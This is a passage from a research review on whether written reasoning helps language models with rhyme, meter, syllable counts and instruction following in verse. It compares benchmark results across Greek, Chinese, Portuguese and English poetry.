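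In the second, the model picks the right character but puts it in the wrong rhyme group. DeepSeek-R1 rhymed a syllable spelled *qu* with one spelled *gu*. The two look like a rhyme in pinyin, but the *u* in *qu* stands for a different vowel, the one in French "tu", so they belong to different groups in the table. The written step caused the error, because the model compared spellings as if they were sounds. The prompt included the right table, but the model still had to know which vowel the letter stood for. An English model that accepts "orbit" as a rhyme for "rabbit" makes the same mistake.

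A few traces failed in other ways. In some, the model wrote that its line might break the rhyme but submitted it anyway. In others, the final answer differed from the line chosen in the trace.

The test doesn't check whether the lines make sense. One failed line ends with the same three characters twice in a row, and a line like that would have passed if its sounds had matched. The scores therefore show only how much reasoning helps a model end a line on the right sound, not whether it helps the model write a good line.

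### When a program checks the rhymes

A developer can have a program check the rhymes instead of relying on the model's own knowledge of sound. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina wrote one that divides Greek words into syllables, finds the stress from the written accents and compares the sounds from the stressed vowel onward. They asked three models for short poems with a particular type of rhyme, 26 requests in all. Each model answered once without the program and once with it. When the program was used, it checked every draft and sent the model a description of any errors, such as stress on the second-to-last syllable instead of the third-to-last. The model then tried again, up to 15 times.

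| Model | Valid poems without the program | Valid poems with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 3.8% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 42.3% |
| Claude 4.5 | 0% | 34.6% |

The scores without the program probably make the poems look worse than they were. A poem counted as valid only if every rhyme had exactly the requested features, and some requests were unusual. Claude 3.7, for example, rhymed the Greek words for "hard" and "treasure". This is a good rhyme, but it failed because the words share the consonant before the stressed vowel, which the request ruled out. With the program, Claude 3.7 met all six requests for basic rhymes. None of the three models met the two requests that combined several features with a rhyme across a word boundary, such as "grab it" and "rabbit".

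The gain has several sources: up to 14 further attempts, the program's ability to pick out a valid draft, and its advice on what to fix. The further attempts alone could account for a lot. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, then over $n$ independent attempts it succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^{n}$$

Claude 3.7 wrote one valid poem in 26 without the program. At that rate, 15 attempts would produce a valid poem about 44% of the time, and the program's advice and the model's revisions would account for the other 29 points or so of the rise to 73%. But one success in 26 gives only a very rough estimate of the true rate. If the true rate were 8.4%, extra attempts alone would explain the entire rise, and the model would still write no more than one valid poem in 26 about a third of the time. For GPT-4o and Claude 4.5, extra attempts alone would explain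 the rise if the true rates were only 3.6% and 2.8%.

This calculation assumes that all the requests are equally hard, which they aren't, so further attempts probably contributed less than it suggests. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina also print cases where a model fixed exactly the fault that the program had identified. The models wrote and revised the drafts, but whether the gain came from repetition or advice, it depended on the program to tell valid rhymes from invalid ones. The study never had a model check its own rhymes in writing without the program, so none of the improvement can be credited to such checking. To measure its effect, a researcher would have to give the model the same 15 attempts and let it judge the drafts itself.

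The same program checked the drafts and scored the poems, so a bad rhyme that its rules wrongly accepted would count as a success. In the checking formula, the program can be treated as accepting no wrong drafts only if its definition of a rhyme is right. The program also ignores meaning and grammar. In one poem that the study presents as a successful correction, the two rhyming lines end, translated literally, "is hidden I love" and "a sweet dream that I hold me". The verbs rhyme, but neither fits its sentence. The models also made up words to meet the program's rules. Claude 4.5 did this most often. Some of its inventions work well, such as a word for "fire-colored" built like the Greek word for "golden", but others mean nothing.

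### English couplets, and how far the results carry over

A search of research preprints found no test in which the same model writes English couplets with thinking on and with thinking off. The closest evidence comes from models that answered without writing out their reasoning first. The larger Qwen3 models that Hanna and Ameisen tested rhymed more than half of their couplets. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found a wide range of rhymes in poems by open models, from about 3,800 different rhyming words for Qwen3 4B to about 6,900 for OLMo 3.1 32B, counting only lines at most two apart. But a count of successful rhymes doesn't show how often a model tried to rhyme and failed. Qwen3 models have both modes, so rerunning the same 985 first lines with thinking on would be a straightforward way to make the missing comparison.

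GPT-4o found a rhyme in a single silent pass in 83% of the Chinese lines, which suggests that written reasoning adds little when a strong model needs a common one-syllable rhyme, since it can usually find one without it. Reasoning should help most when two sounds have to match at once, or when the rhyme is so unusual that the model hasn't learned the pair from other poems. "Grab it" meets both conditions, so reasoning may help more with the carrot couplet than with one that ends on "night".

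The gain from written reasoning could be smaller or larger in English. The Chinese prompt included a complete table of rhyme groups, but a table that short could not cover English, so the model would have to recall the sounds itself. English spelling gives some clues to pronunciation, which helps a model that answers at once, but it could also lead a model that reasons first to accept false rhymes like "cough" and "tough".

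When a model doesn't know how a word sounds, it can reason at length and still get the rhyme wrong. Qwen3 0.6B gained only six points from thinking on the easier Chinese lines. The problem is likely to be worse in languages with less training text. In the test by Plecháč and colleagues, Claude agreed with one of the two experts on French poems as closely as the experts agreed with each other, but no model scored above 0.54 on Slovene. In Greek, Claude 4.5 identified 66% of rhymes stressed on the last syllable and 22% of those stressed on the third-to-last, averaged over plain and step-by-step prompts, each with and without added examples. A pronouncing dictionary would help in such cases if it contains the words the model uses.

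## Whether written reasoning improves meter and syllable count

Once a model has settled on "rabbit" and built a sentence that leads to it, the carrot couplet rhymes, but it may still not scan. "Rabbit" fills only the last two syllables of a ten-syllable line, and meter constrains all ten. If a model gets each syllable right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it gets a whole passage of $n$ syllables right with probability

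$$q^{n}$$

With $q = 0.95$, this is 60% for one line of ten syllables and 8% for five such lines. Real syllables are not independent, since one extra syllable shifts everything after it, but meter still gives a model more chances to go wrong than rhyme does. A written check therefore has more possible errors to catch. To check meter, the model has to count the syllables and work out which ones are stressed (or, in Chinese, which tone each one has), and it can't read either directly from its tokens.

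### Scanning two lines of Shakespeare

Scanning a line means dividing it into syllables, marking the stresses and comparing the result with the meter. The table shows two lines of Shakespeare's Sonnet 129 scanned this way, with stress marks from *TrochAIc* (Glaser, 2025). A slash marks a stressed syllable and an x an unstressed one. The meter is iambic pentameter, which has five pairs of syllables per line, each an unstressed syllable followed by a stressed one.

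| Syllable | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter | x | / | x | / | x | / | x | / | x | / |
| Line 8 | On | pur- | pose | laid | to | make | the | ta- | ker | mad |
| Stress | x | / | x | / | x | / | x | / | x | / |
| Line 4 | Sav- | age, | ex- | treme, | rude, | cru- | el, | not | to | trust |
| Stress | / | x | x | / | / | / | x | / | x | / |

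Line 8 has ten syllables. "Purpose" and "taker" are stressed on the first syllable, as a dictionary would confirm. Words of one syllable need more judgment, but "laid", "make" and "mad" naturally carry stress here, while "on", "to" and "the" do not. The stresses match the meter exactly.

Line 4 is harder. It has ten syllables only if "cruel" counts as two, and many speakers pronounce it as one. The first syllable and "rude", in the fifth position, are both stressed where the meter calls for unstressed syllables. Readers still accept the line as pentameter because poets often reverse the stress of the first two syllables. Glaser found the resulting pattern, two unstressed syllables between two stressed ones, in about 30% of lines in eighteenth-century blank verse. A checker that rejected every mismatch would reject many good lines.

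Glaser asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to scan Shakespeare's Sonnet 129, with a scansion of another Shakespeare sonnet as an example. Claude's stress marks matched his reference in only two of the 14 lines, both regular. In "A bliss in proof and proved, a very woe", which is also regular, it stressed "a" and the second syllable of "very" but not "woe". For "Is lust in action; and till action, lust", it gave eleven marks for ten syllables. A much smaller model that Glaser had trained on about 100,000 scanned lines matched the reference in eight of the 14. He did not compare thinking with non-thinking mode, so the test can't show whether reasoning would have helped Claude. The errors suggest that Claude would be an unreliable judge of its own meter.

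### Keeping count silently

Experiments on silent planning in verse, such as those by Ma and Rui, have looked for planning of rhymes. A search found no similar experiments on meter, so nobody seems to have tested whether a model plans a line's length or stresses before writing it.

The closest evidence comes from prose. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks text into lines of a fixed width. The model keeps a running count of characters by adding up the lengths of its tokens. Attention heads use the count to estimate how much room is left, and the model starts a new line when the next word would not fit. The researchers confirmed this by changing the activations, and they found character sequences that disrupt the count.

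A model can therefore keep a running total without writing it down. It might do the same with syllables, since Liao and Shi found that activations hold a good deal of information about syllable counts. But breaking a line of prose only requires stopping before the line runs out of room, while a poet has to end on exactly the right syllable, often with a particular word, and must choose the earlier words to fit the remaining space.

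### Counting in writing

Jang and colleagues wrote a prompt that shows a model how to count syllables in writing, using the sentence "Grace has resigned herself to simply completing the upbringing of her teenage daughter!" The prompt puts a syllable count after each word, such as one for "Grace" and two for "resigned", and then adds the counts to get 22. The model has the easy task of counting the syllables in one word at a time, and it writes down each count.

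In *SyntaxBench*, the test of letter and string operations, the effect of thinking varied with the model and the task. Three of its eight open models have results both with and without thinking, but two of the comparisons are doubtful. DeepSeek-R1-32B still reasoned in its "non-thinking" setting, which only turned off the recording of that reasoning. Gemma 4 31B averaged zero recorded thinking tokens even in thinking mode, so it may not have reasoned at all. The record may also be wrong, because it shows zeros for another model that ran only in thinking mode.

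That leaves Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows its accuracy with four worked examples in the prompt, averaged over English words and random strings of letters.

| Task | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Count the characters in a string | 98.0% | 100% |
| Say whether a string contains a letter | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| Find the longest string in a list | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Recognize a palindrome | 95.2% | 88.6% |
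| Count the edits that turn one string into another | 32.8% | 29.8% |

Thinking helped slightly with counting and hurt most with palindromes, where it made the model miss more of the real ones. But when the prompt contained no examples, thinking raised the palindrome score from 91.9% to 95.5%.

Qwen3.6-27B had almost no room to improve at counting characters, the task most like counting syllables. Models had more room to improve on words that the tokenizer splits into many tokens. Across models running without thinking or examples, accuracy on English words fell from 98% for one-token words to 46% for words of six or more tokens. With thinking, it fell from 100% to 75%. The two groups contain different models, so thinking may not explain the whole difference.

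These results are relevant to meter because counting syllables also requires a model to identify parts of its tokens and keep a total, though they don't measure how well models write verse. "Cruel" always has five letters, but its number of syllables depends on pronunciation. The models also received finished strings, whereas a poet has to compose a line of the right length.

### Scanning Portuguese verse

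Calegario and Valença (2026), in *Who Can Scan a Verse?*, tested scansion itself by asking 24 models to divide 500 lines of Brazilian poetry into poetic syllables, mark the stressed ones and identify the last stress, where Portuguese poets stop counting. A poetic syllable can span more than one word. "Teus formosos quinze anos" ("your lovely fifteen years") has eight grammatical syllables, but the end of "quinze" merges with the start of "anos", leaving seven. The last stress falls on the sixth, so the line counts as six syllables.

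The strictest score requires every syllable, stress and formatting mark to be right. A second score, from 0 to 100, measures only how well the model divided the syllables, regardless of notation. The table shows selected models, each in its better setting.

| Model | Whole line right | Syllable division |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trained on the task | 82.4% | 97.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.8% | 86.8 |
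| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.4% | 71.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.2% | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.6% | 76.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking off, divided most syllables correctly but found only 68% of those that run across words. Training GPT-4.1 on 7,040 scanned lines raised the share of lines it scanned perfectly from 9% to 82%. De la Rosa, Ros and González-Blanco (2020), in *Predicting metrical patterns in Spanish poetry with language models*, had already found that older and smaller models could scan Spanish verse reasonably well after such training. Part of GPT-4.1's gain in Portuguese probably comes from learning the notation and the tendencies of the rule-based program that supplied the answers. Some lines have more than one valid scansion, but the benchmark accepts only the program's version.

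Calegario and Valença also ran a pilot with nine reasoning models, and none got any line completely right. But the pilot had only ten lines, and a model that gets 9% of lines right, as GPT-4.1 does, would fail on all ten about 38% of the time.

Many of the failures also had little to do with meter. GPT-5 Nano used about 8,100 tokens of reasoning per line, close to its limit, and returned nothing for eight of the ten lines. Two of the Qwen3 models put stress marks after syllables instead of before them. A Gemini Pro model broke off in the middle of each line, after about 488 tokens of reasoning and 20 tokens of answer. That total is just under the 512-token limit meant for models that don't reason, so the model may have run under that limit instead of the larger one.

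DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.5 on syllable division, about the same as DeepSeek V3 with three worked examples and well above V3 without them (about 65). The comparison is weak because one model was tested on ten lines and the other on 500, but it provides no evidence that reasoning made R1 worse at finding syllables.

Calegario and Valença say that extended reasoning can be counterproductive for scansion, though they call their evidence preliminary. Their pilot mainly shows that a reasoning model can run out of tokens or ignore the required notation. To find out whether extended reasoning improves scansion, they would have to run Claude Opus 4.6, which can work with or without it, on the same 500 lines with it turned on. The answer matters for drafting because a model checks its drafts by scanning them. According to the checking formula, a model that often miscounts accepts too many bad lines for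 more drafts to help much.

### Writing to a Chinese tune pattern

Syllables are easier to count in Chinese verse because each character is one syllable, but the tone rules offset that advantage. A *ci* poem follows a named tune pattern, which sets the number of lines, the number of characters in each line and the tone class at most positions. Many patterns also have several historical versions.

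Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CCiV*, asked 17 models for poems in 30 tune patterns. One prompt gave only the pattern's name and a title, and another also specified the line lengths and tones of the standard version. The table shows how often every line in a poem had the right number of characters.

| Model | Name only, standard version | Name only, any version | Pattern spelled out, standard version |
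|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 39.0% | 50.7% | 78.7% |
| GLM-4-plus | 42.0% | 51.0% | 70.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 12.0% | 14.7% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.7% | 80.3% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.3% | 68.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.7% | 58.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20.7% | 26.3% | 4.0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that spelling out the form helps capable models and can hurt weaker ones. But when any historical version of the form counted (middle column), Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did at least as well when given only its name. These three could already write well-formed poems, so the longer prompt may mainly have told them which version to write. Qwen-max, GLM-4-plus and QwQ-32B improved by much more than this would explain.

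The study also reports that tones are harder than line lengths. This result is partly due to the scoring, because a poem with one line of the wrong length also gets zero for tone. When given only the name, DeepSeek-R1 used an acceptable tone for about 94% of the characters in its well-formed poems, and GPT-4o did so for 89%. At 94%, a 50-character poem would still have about three characters with the wrong tone.

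Zhao and colleagues tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, but did not run any model with thinking both on and off. In a trace they print, R1 works through the structure, tones and rhymes before it writes. When the pattern was spelled out, R1 scored slightly below Qwen2.5 72B, a non-reasoning model, on line lengths and tones.

In *PoeTone*, Qu, Yuan and Färber (2025) come closer to testing written reasoning. They had 18 models write *ci* poems in 20 tune patterns under five prompts. Their score is out of 100, with 40 points for line lengths and 30 each for tones and rhyme. The table gives the average score across all 18 models for four of the prompts.

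| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 47.2 |
| Request with one example poem | 56.2 |
| Request with the rules of the pattern | 46.6 |
| Model states the rules first, then writes | 45.7 |

An example poem raised scores by nine points, but rules did not raise them on average, whether the prompt supplied the rules or the model wrote them out. The effect varied by model, as writing out the rules first lowered GPT-4o's score from 79 to 71 and raised Qwen3-8B's from 60 to 63.

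Qu and colleagues read some of the reasoning and found that the models often wrote out the rules correctly and then broke them in the poem. They suspect that the extra text made the models less able to keep to the form. But they didn't prompt the models to write trial lines, count or make corrections, so they tested written planning without checking, similar to the planning in the writing traces that Liu and colleagues examined.

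Qu and colleagues then used a program to do the checking. It scored several poems for each request and kept the best. The researchers trained three small models on the selected poems, and scores improved by at most 5.88%.

Newer models still have trouble judging constraints that cover a whole line. In *Neo-Classic* (2026), a test on classical Chinese poetry, Gemini-3-Pro identified parallel couplets, whose two lines match in grammar, 55% of the time, compared with 80% for human experts.

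### Familiar and unfamiliar counts

A model may not need to count syllables if it has seen a form often enough. Glaser argues that models can now write English haiku in the usual 5-7-5 syllables because the internet is full of them, but can't reliably write a "Haiku+1" in 6-8-6. He compares this to codes that shift each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. Models handle a shift of 13 well, which is common online, but struggle with a shift of 14.

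*Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026) supports the first half of his argument. All of Gemini 2.5's haiku had both the 5-7-5 pattern and a season word, as did 91.7% of GPT-5's and 83.3% of those from the small model Gemma-2B. The study counts morae, the short sound units of Japanese, which are easier to identify from written Japanese than syllables are from written English. The samples may also have been very small, since 91.7% is 11 out of 12. Glaser gives no figures for 6-8-6, so the second half of his argument remains untested.

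Models also seem to have absorbed iambic pentameter. Glaser trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 1,000 pairs of consecutive lines from *Paradise Lost*, with no information about syllables or stress, and it kept to ten syllables. GPT-4o's blank verse is more regular than human blank verse. Three unstressed syllables in a row appear in 41% of the eighteenth-century lines he scanned but in only 5% of GPT-4o's. When he asked GPT-4o for reversed stresses, the pattern that such reversals produce became rarer. GPT-4o seems good at reproducing a standard rhythm but unable to adjust it on request.

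Models can also write a familiar pattern instead of the one requested. *Lang Tao Sha*, one of the tune patterns in *CCiV*, has 28 characters, but a longer form with almost the same name has 54. When Zhao and colleagues asked for the 28-character form by name, nearly all the models wrote the 54-character one.

Anecdotal accounts from people who write with models fit this picture. The postscript to *Passage*, a poem written with DeepSeek-R1, describes the model as mediocre at reasoning about meter and much better at picking it up from a sample stanza. This agrees with the gain from example poems in *PoeTone*. In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) spent seven months teaching GPT-4 to write Hebrew poetry through rounds of criticism and revision. It learned to write coherent free verse, but they could not get it to follow classical rhyme and meter. They suspect that predicting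 the next word leaves no room for the planning that rhyme requires, but Claude 3.5 Haiku also writes one word at a time and still planned the rhyme word "rabbit" ahead.

If models write 5-7-5 from memory and have to count for 6-8-6, thinking mode should help much more with 6-8-6. A researcher could test this by having a model write both forms with thinking mode on and off, then counting the syllables with a pronouncing dictionary. The researcher could also check whether the reasoning text contains any counting, which the scores in *CCiV* and *PoeTone* do not show.

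## Whether written reasoning helps or harms meaning and other instructions

A line such as "And ate the whole of it like a rabbit" can rhyme and scan without explaining why the man grabbed the carrot. Form and sense compete because every rule of form excludes some lines that would have made good sense. If $F$ is the set of lines that fit the rhyme and meter, and $m(x)$ is how well a line $x$ makes sense in the poem, then

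$$\max_{x \in F} m(x) \le \max_{x} m(x)$$

The best line that fits the form can be no better than the best line overall. But models rarely find the best line with or without a required form, and a required rhyme can push a writer past the first dull phrase to a better one. Written reasoning could ease the trade-off between form and meaning by giving the model more lines to choose from. It could worsen the trade-off if the model uses its reasoning to check rhymes and syllables and accepts any line that passes. The model might also lose track of other instructions, such as the subject or a length limit.

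### Instructions that models break after reasoning

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 15 models followed instructions with and without reasoning on two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three rules that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions whose rules often depend on one another, and a language model does part of the scoring.

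For most models, "reasoning" meant prompting the model to think step by step about the constraints before answering. Two comparisons used models trained to reason: Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. The table shows the percentage of rules that selected models followed.

| Model | IFEval: no reasoning | IFEval: reasoning | ComplexBench: no reasoning | ComplexBench: reasoning |
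|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, prompted | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking mode | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 against R1 | 85.2 | 83.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |

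On IFEval, the reasoning prompt lowered the score of every prompted model in the published results except Mixtral, and the average loss was 5.6 points. On ComplexBench, every model's score fell. The two comparisons with trained reasoning show much smaller losses, from 0.1 to 1.9 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides the cleaner comparison because the same model can run with or without reasoning. Its loss on IFEval is about two prompts out of 541, which could easily be chance.

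Some of the larger losses may come from the scoring. One IFEval prompt asks for a haiku in Italian about a yacht, with at least four *n*'s and no commas. After reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote "Panfilo bianco / Naviga onde infinite / Vento nel mattino" (roughly "White yacht / sails endless waves / wind in the morning"). The poem follows all three rules, but Li and colleagues count it as breaking the comma rule because the reasoning before it contains commas, although they say elsewhere that they scored only the answers. They list commas, English words in foreign-language replies and overlong text as typical failures after reasoning. Reasoning text would fail in all three ways if a program scored it by mistake. The paper doesn't show how often this happened.

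The haiku also has six syllables in its last line instead of five, a fault IFEval doesn't check. The model planned lines of five, seven and five syllables in its reasoning but never counted them.

### Where reasoning helped and where it hurt

Li and colleagues examined the cases where reasoning changed the result and found that it often helped models meet exact requirements of form, such as producing valid data formats, using the letter *q* six times or writing exactly 15 words in capitals. In one prompt, a cover letter had to end with a phone number, with nothing after it. Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a full stop. With reasoning, it wrote that even punctuation would break the rule and left the full stop out. Ending a line of verse on a chosen rhyme word, such as "rabbit", is a similar requirement, so these results suggest that reasoning could help with that too.

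The failures had two main causes. Some models planned the content carefully and then broke a simple rule, for example by exceeding a word limit or using capitals in text that had to be lowercase. Others added something helpful that the rules excluded, such as an explanation or a translation. In a prompt for a hotel advertisement, the model had to repeat the request and avoid commas. After reasoning, it repeated one sentence too many, which contained the only comma in the answer.

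The answer could also differ from the choice made in the reasoning, as with DeepSeek-R1's drawings. When asked to name a fashion company, the model chose "Cipher" in its reasoning but answered "Thread". Both names meet the rules, so the change doesn't affect the scores.

### Attention to the words of the request

To explain the losses, Li and colleagues measured how much a model attends to the parts of the prompt that state its rules. GPT-4o first marked those parts, such as "no commas". The researchers then calculated what they call constraint attention:

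$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

$C$ is the set of marked tokens, and $a_j^{(l,t)}$ is layer $l$'s attention to token $j$ as the model writes token $t$, averaged over the layer's heads. The researchers averaged $\alpha$ over the answer's tokens and compared runs with and without reasoning.

Attention to the constraints was usually lower after reasoning. The drop was larger when reasoning had made the answer worse than when it had improved the answer, especially in the early and middle layers. The published plots cover only two small models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

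Part of this fall is automatic, because a head's attention at each step adds up to 1 across all the tokens the model can see. If attention were spread evenly over a prompt of 100 tokens, each token would receive 0.01, and after 300 more tokens of reasoning each would receive 0.0025. The measure would therefore fall even if the model had copied every rule into its reasoning and attended to the copy.

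This dilution doesn't easily explain why attention fell further in the failures, because longer reasoning did not lead to more failures. The correlation between reasoning length and the change in score ranged from −0.18 to 0.15 across models and benchmarks, so length accounted for at most about 3% of the variation. Low attention may therefore be a sign that the model really was neglecting the rules. To show that low attention causes the failures, researchers would have to raise a model's attention to the rules and see whether it followed them more often.

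### Remedies

Li and colleagues tried four ways to recover the losses.

| Remedy | How it works | Effect compared with plain reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | The prompt includes three or four corrected answers with their reasoning | Helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet on IFEval (79.5 to 87.4) but cut Llama 3.1 70B from 77.3 to 44.5 |
| Self-reflection | The model checks its answer against every rule and revises it if necessary | Helped most models on IFEval and hurt most on ComplexBench |
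| Choice by the model | The model decides from the request whether to reason | Helped on ComplexBench, but models chose to reason too often |
| Choice by a classifier | A second model, trained separately for each main model, decides whether to reason | Helped nearly all models on both benchmarks |

Self-reflection is the closest of these to checking a draft of a poem. On IFEval, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 92.1 and DeepSeek-V3 to 88.3, both above their scores without reasoning. Written reasoning can therefore help a model follow simple rules if the model uses it to check finished text, whereas reasoning only beforehand can make the model follow them less well. Reflection lowered the smallest models' scores, probably because they judged their own answers badly.

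The classifier gave the most consistent gains, but it did so by skipping reasoning where reasoning was likely to hurt. On IFEval, 10 of the 13 models scored higher when they never reasoned than when they used the classifier. The comparison is slightly uneven because the classifier was trained on half of the prompts.

### Newer models and the sense of a poem

All the models in *When Thinking Fails* date from early 2025 or before, so the study can't show whether newer reasoning models have the same problem. The small losses of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 suggest that good training reduces the problem. The closest evidence for models from 2026 is about understanding poems. The table shows how many percentage points four models gained from thinking on each task in *Do Large Language Models Perform Well on Comprehending Poetic Logic*, the test on modern Chinese poetry.

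| Model | Put stanzas in order | Put lines in order | Fill in a missing image | Choose the sentence that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +3.0 | +18.3 | +10.0 | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.6 | +25.6 | +7.0 | +3.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +4.5 | +8.5 | +4.6 | −0.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | +8.1 | +21.6 | +7.5 | +2.7 |

Thinking helped most with ordering lines, where a model can write out several arrangements and compare them. It helped least with choosing the sentence that fits a gap in the poem. For this task, professional poets rewrote wrong options that shared the right answer's imagery, so that a model had to judge whether the whole sentence belonged.

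A model drafting verse needs the same kind of judgment to decide whether a line ending in "habit" makes sense. Even with thinking on, these four models chose the right sentence less than half the time. Written reasoning may therefore do little to help a model check meaning, even where it helps the model check form.

### Form and quality in English poems

In *POEMetric*, Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026) scored form and quality separately. They collected 203 English poems by humans in seven fixed forms, mostly ballads (95) and sonnets (71), with some villanelles, ghazals, sestinas, limericks and pantoums. They then gave 30 models the form, meter, rhyme scheme and theme of each poem, and the models wrote 6,090 poems to match. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated every poem from 1 to 5 on ten questions. The table shows some of the average scores.

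| Author | Form | Theme | Creativity | Emotional resonance | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | – | 4.02 | 4.06 | 4.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14 | 4.98 | 3.31 | 3.53 | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.26 | 4.99 | 2.90 | 3.34 | 3.11 |
| GPT-4o | 3.70 | 4.95 | 2.91 | 3.18 | 2.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.74 | 4.99 | 2.84 | 3.19 | 2.93 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.41 | 4.98 | 2.91 | 3.31 | 2.90 |
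| QwQ-32B | 2.62 | 4.96 | 2.95 | 3.27 | 2.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.29 | 4.91 | 2.15 | 2.46 | 1.92 |

All the models kept to the theme almost perfectly, so they don't seem to have lost the subject while working on the form. But a poem can stay on its subject and still contain lines that make little sense, and none of the ten questions directly measures that. The human poems were well ahead in creativity, emotional effect and overall quality.

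Reasoning models did not consistently do better than other models. Averaged over the measures, GPT-4o and the older GPT-4 ranked above the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest overall quality of the models in the table, but it scored lower on form than GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, had the second-highest creativity score and the second-lowest form score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons, scored highest on form. The study did not compare the same model with thinking on and off, so differences in size and training could account for all of these results.

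R1 and QwQ-32B scored weakly in form and strongly in the other qualities, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning made models focus too much on form. In the reasoning trace that the researchers print, R1 plans the theme stanza by stanza and covers literary devices as well as meter and rhyme.

### The trouble with a language model as judge

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its own poems and its competitors', and gave itself the highest form score, 4.26 out of 5. But a program that checked meter and rhyme with a pronouncing dictionary passed only half of its poems. Favoritism can't explain the whole difference, because human experts gave a small sample of Gemini's poems 4.10 for form. Both the experts and Gemini may have been too lenient, or the program may have been too strict. The program's results also don't allow a fair comparison with human poems, because the researchers had used the program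 to select them.

Gemini also recognized 80 of the 203 human poems, either by recalling the text or by identifying the poet's style, so some of the high scores for human poems may reflect the poet's reputation. The experts recognized only one of the 13 human poems they read.

Seven experts rated 58 poems, and their agreement with Gemini was modest. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.36 when near misses counted as partial agreement. The experts rated human poems about one point above the best model's for overall quality (3.46 against 2.40), and Gemini's ratings showed nearly the same gap, so the main result doesn't depend on Gemini alone. Small differences between models do depend on Gemini's ratings alone, because the experts read only about nine poems from each of five models.

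The other models the researchers tried as judges were worse. In a pilot, DeepSeek-R1's scores for overall quality averaged 4.26 and hardly varied, while the experts' scores averaged 2.43 and varied widely. A model that rates nearly every poem highly is a poor checker of its own drafts, though R1 might still be more critical of a single line while it writes.

### Training a model to reason about poems

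Reasoning may help a poem only if a model has learned to reason usefully about poems. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) tested RARO, a training method that needs examples of good answers but no program to check them. They used about 40,000 English poems from the Poetry Foundation and had GPT-5 write, for each poem, a short request it could have answered.

One model plays two roles. As the writer, it reasons about a request and then writes a poem. As the critic, it receives that poem and the human one and has to identify the human poem or declare a tie. For poetry, the rewards are

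| Critic's verdict | Writer's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the human poem | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a tie | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Picks the model's poem | 1 | 0 |

The writer learns to produce poems that the critic can't tell from human ones, while the critic learns to tell them apart. Half of the pairs the critic sees come from earlier in training, so that the writer can't keep returning to old methods that the critic no longer detects.

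Cai and colleagues tested the results on 256 requests. GPT-5 scored each poem from 0 to 100 and also compared it with the human poem. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B, a model that had no earlier training in reasoning:

| Training | Score | Wins against the human poem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 1.2% |
| Human poems only | 65.4 | 5.9% |
| Human poems with added reasoning | 57.7 | 5.1% |
| Reasoning rewarded for making the human poem more probable | 55.4 | 3.9% |
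| RARO | 77.3 | 25.0% |

Adding reasoning to the training examples lowered the score by almost eight points compared with training on the poems alone. The model had written this reasoning itself before training, as an explanation of each human poem. In *POEMetric*, too, most of the models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning wrote worse poems than the models they started from. Liu and colleagues got better writing by training on reasoning traces, but those traces came from a larger model working on writing tasks. The effect of training on reasoning thus seems to depend heavily on which model wrote it and for what kind of task.

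RARO raised the win rate to about four times that of the best supervised method, so the way a model learns to reason matters. But Cai and colleagues did not apply the same training to a writer that answers without reasoning. The gain could come largely from competing with a critic, which might also improve such a writer.

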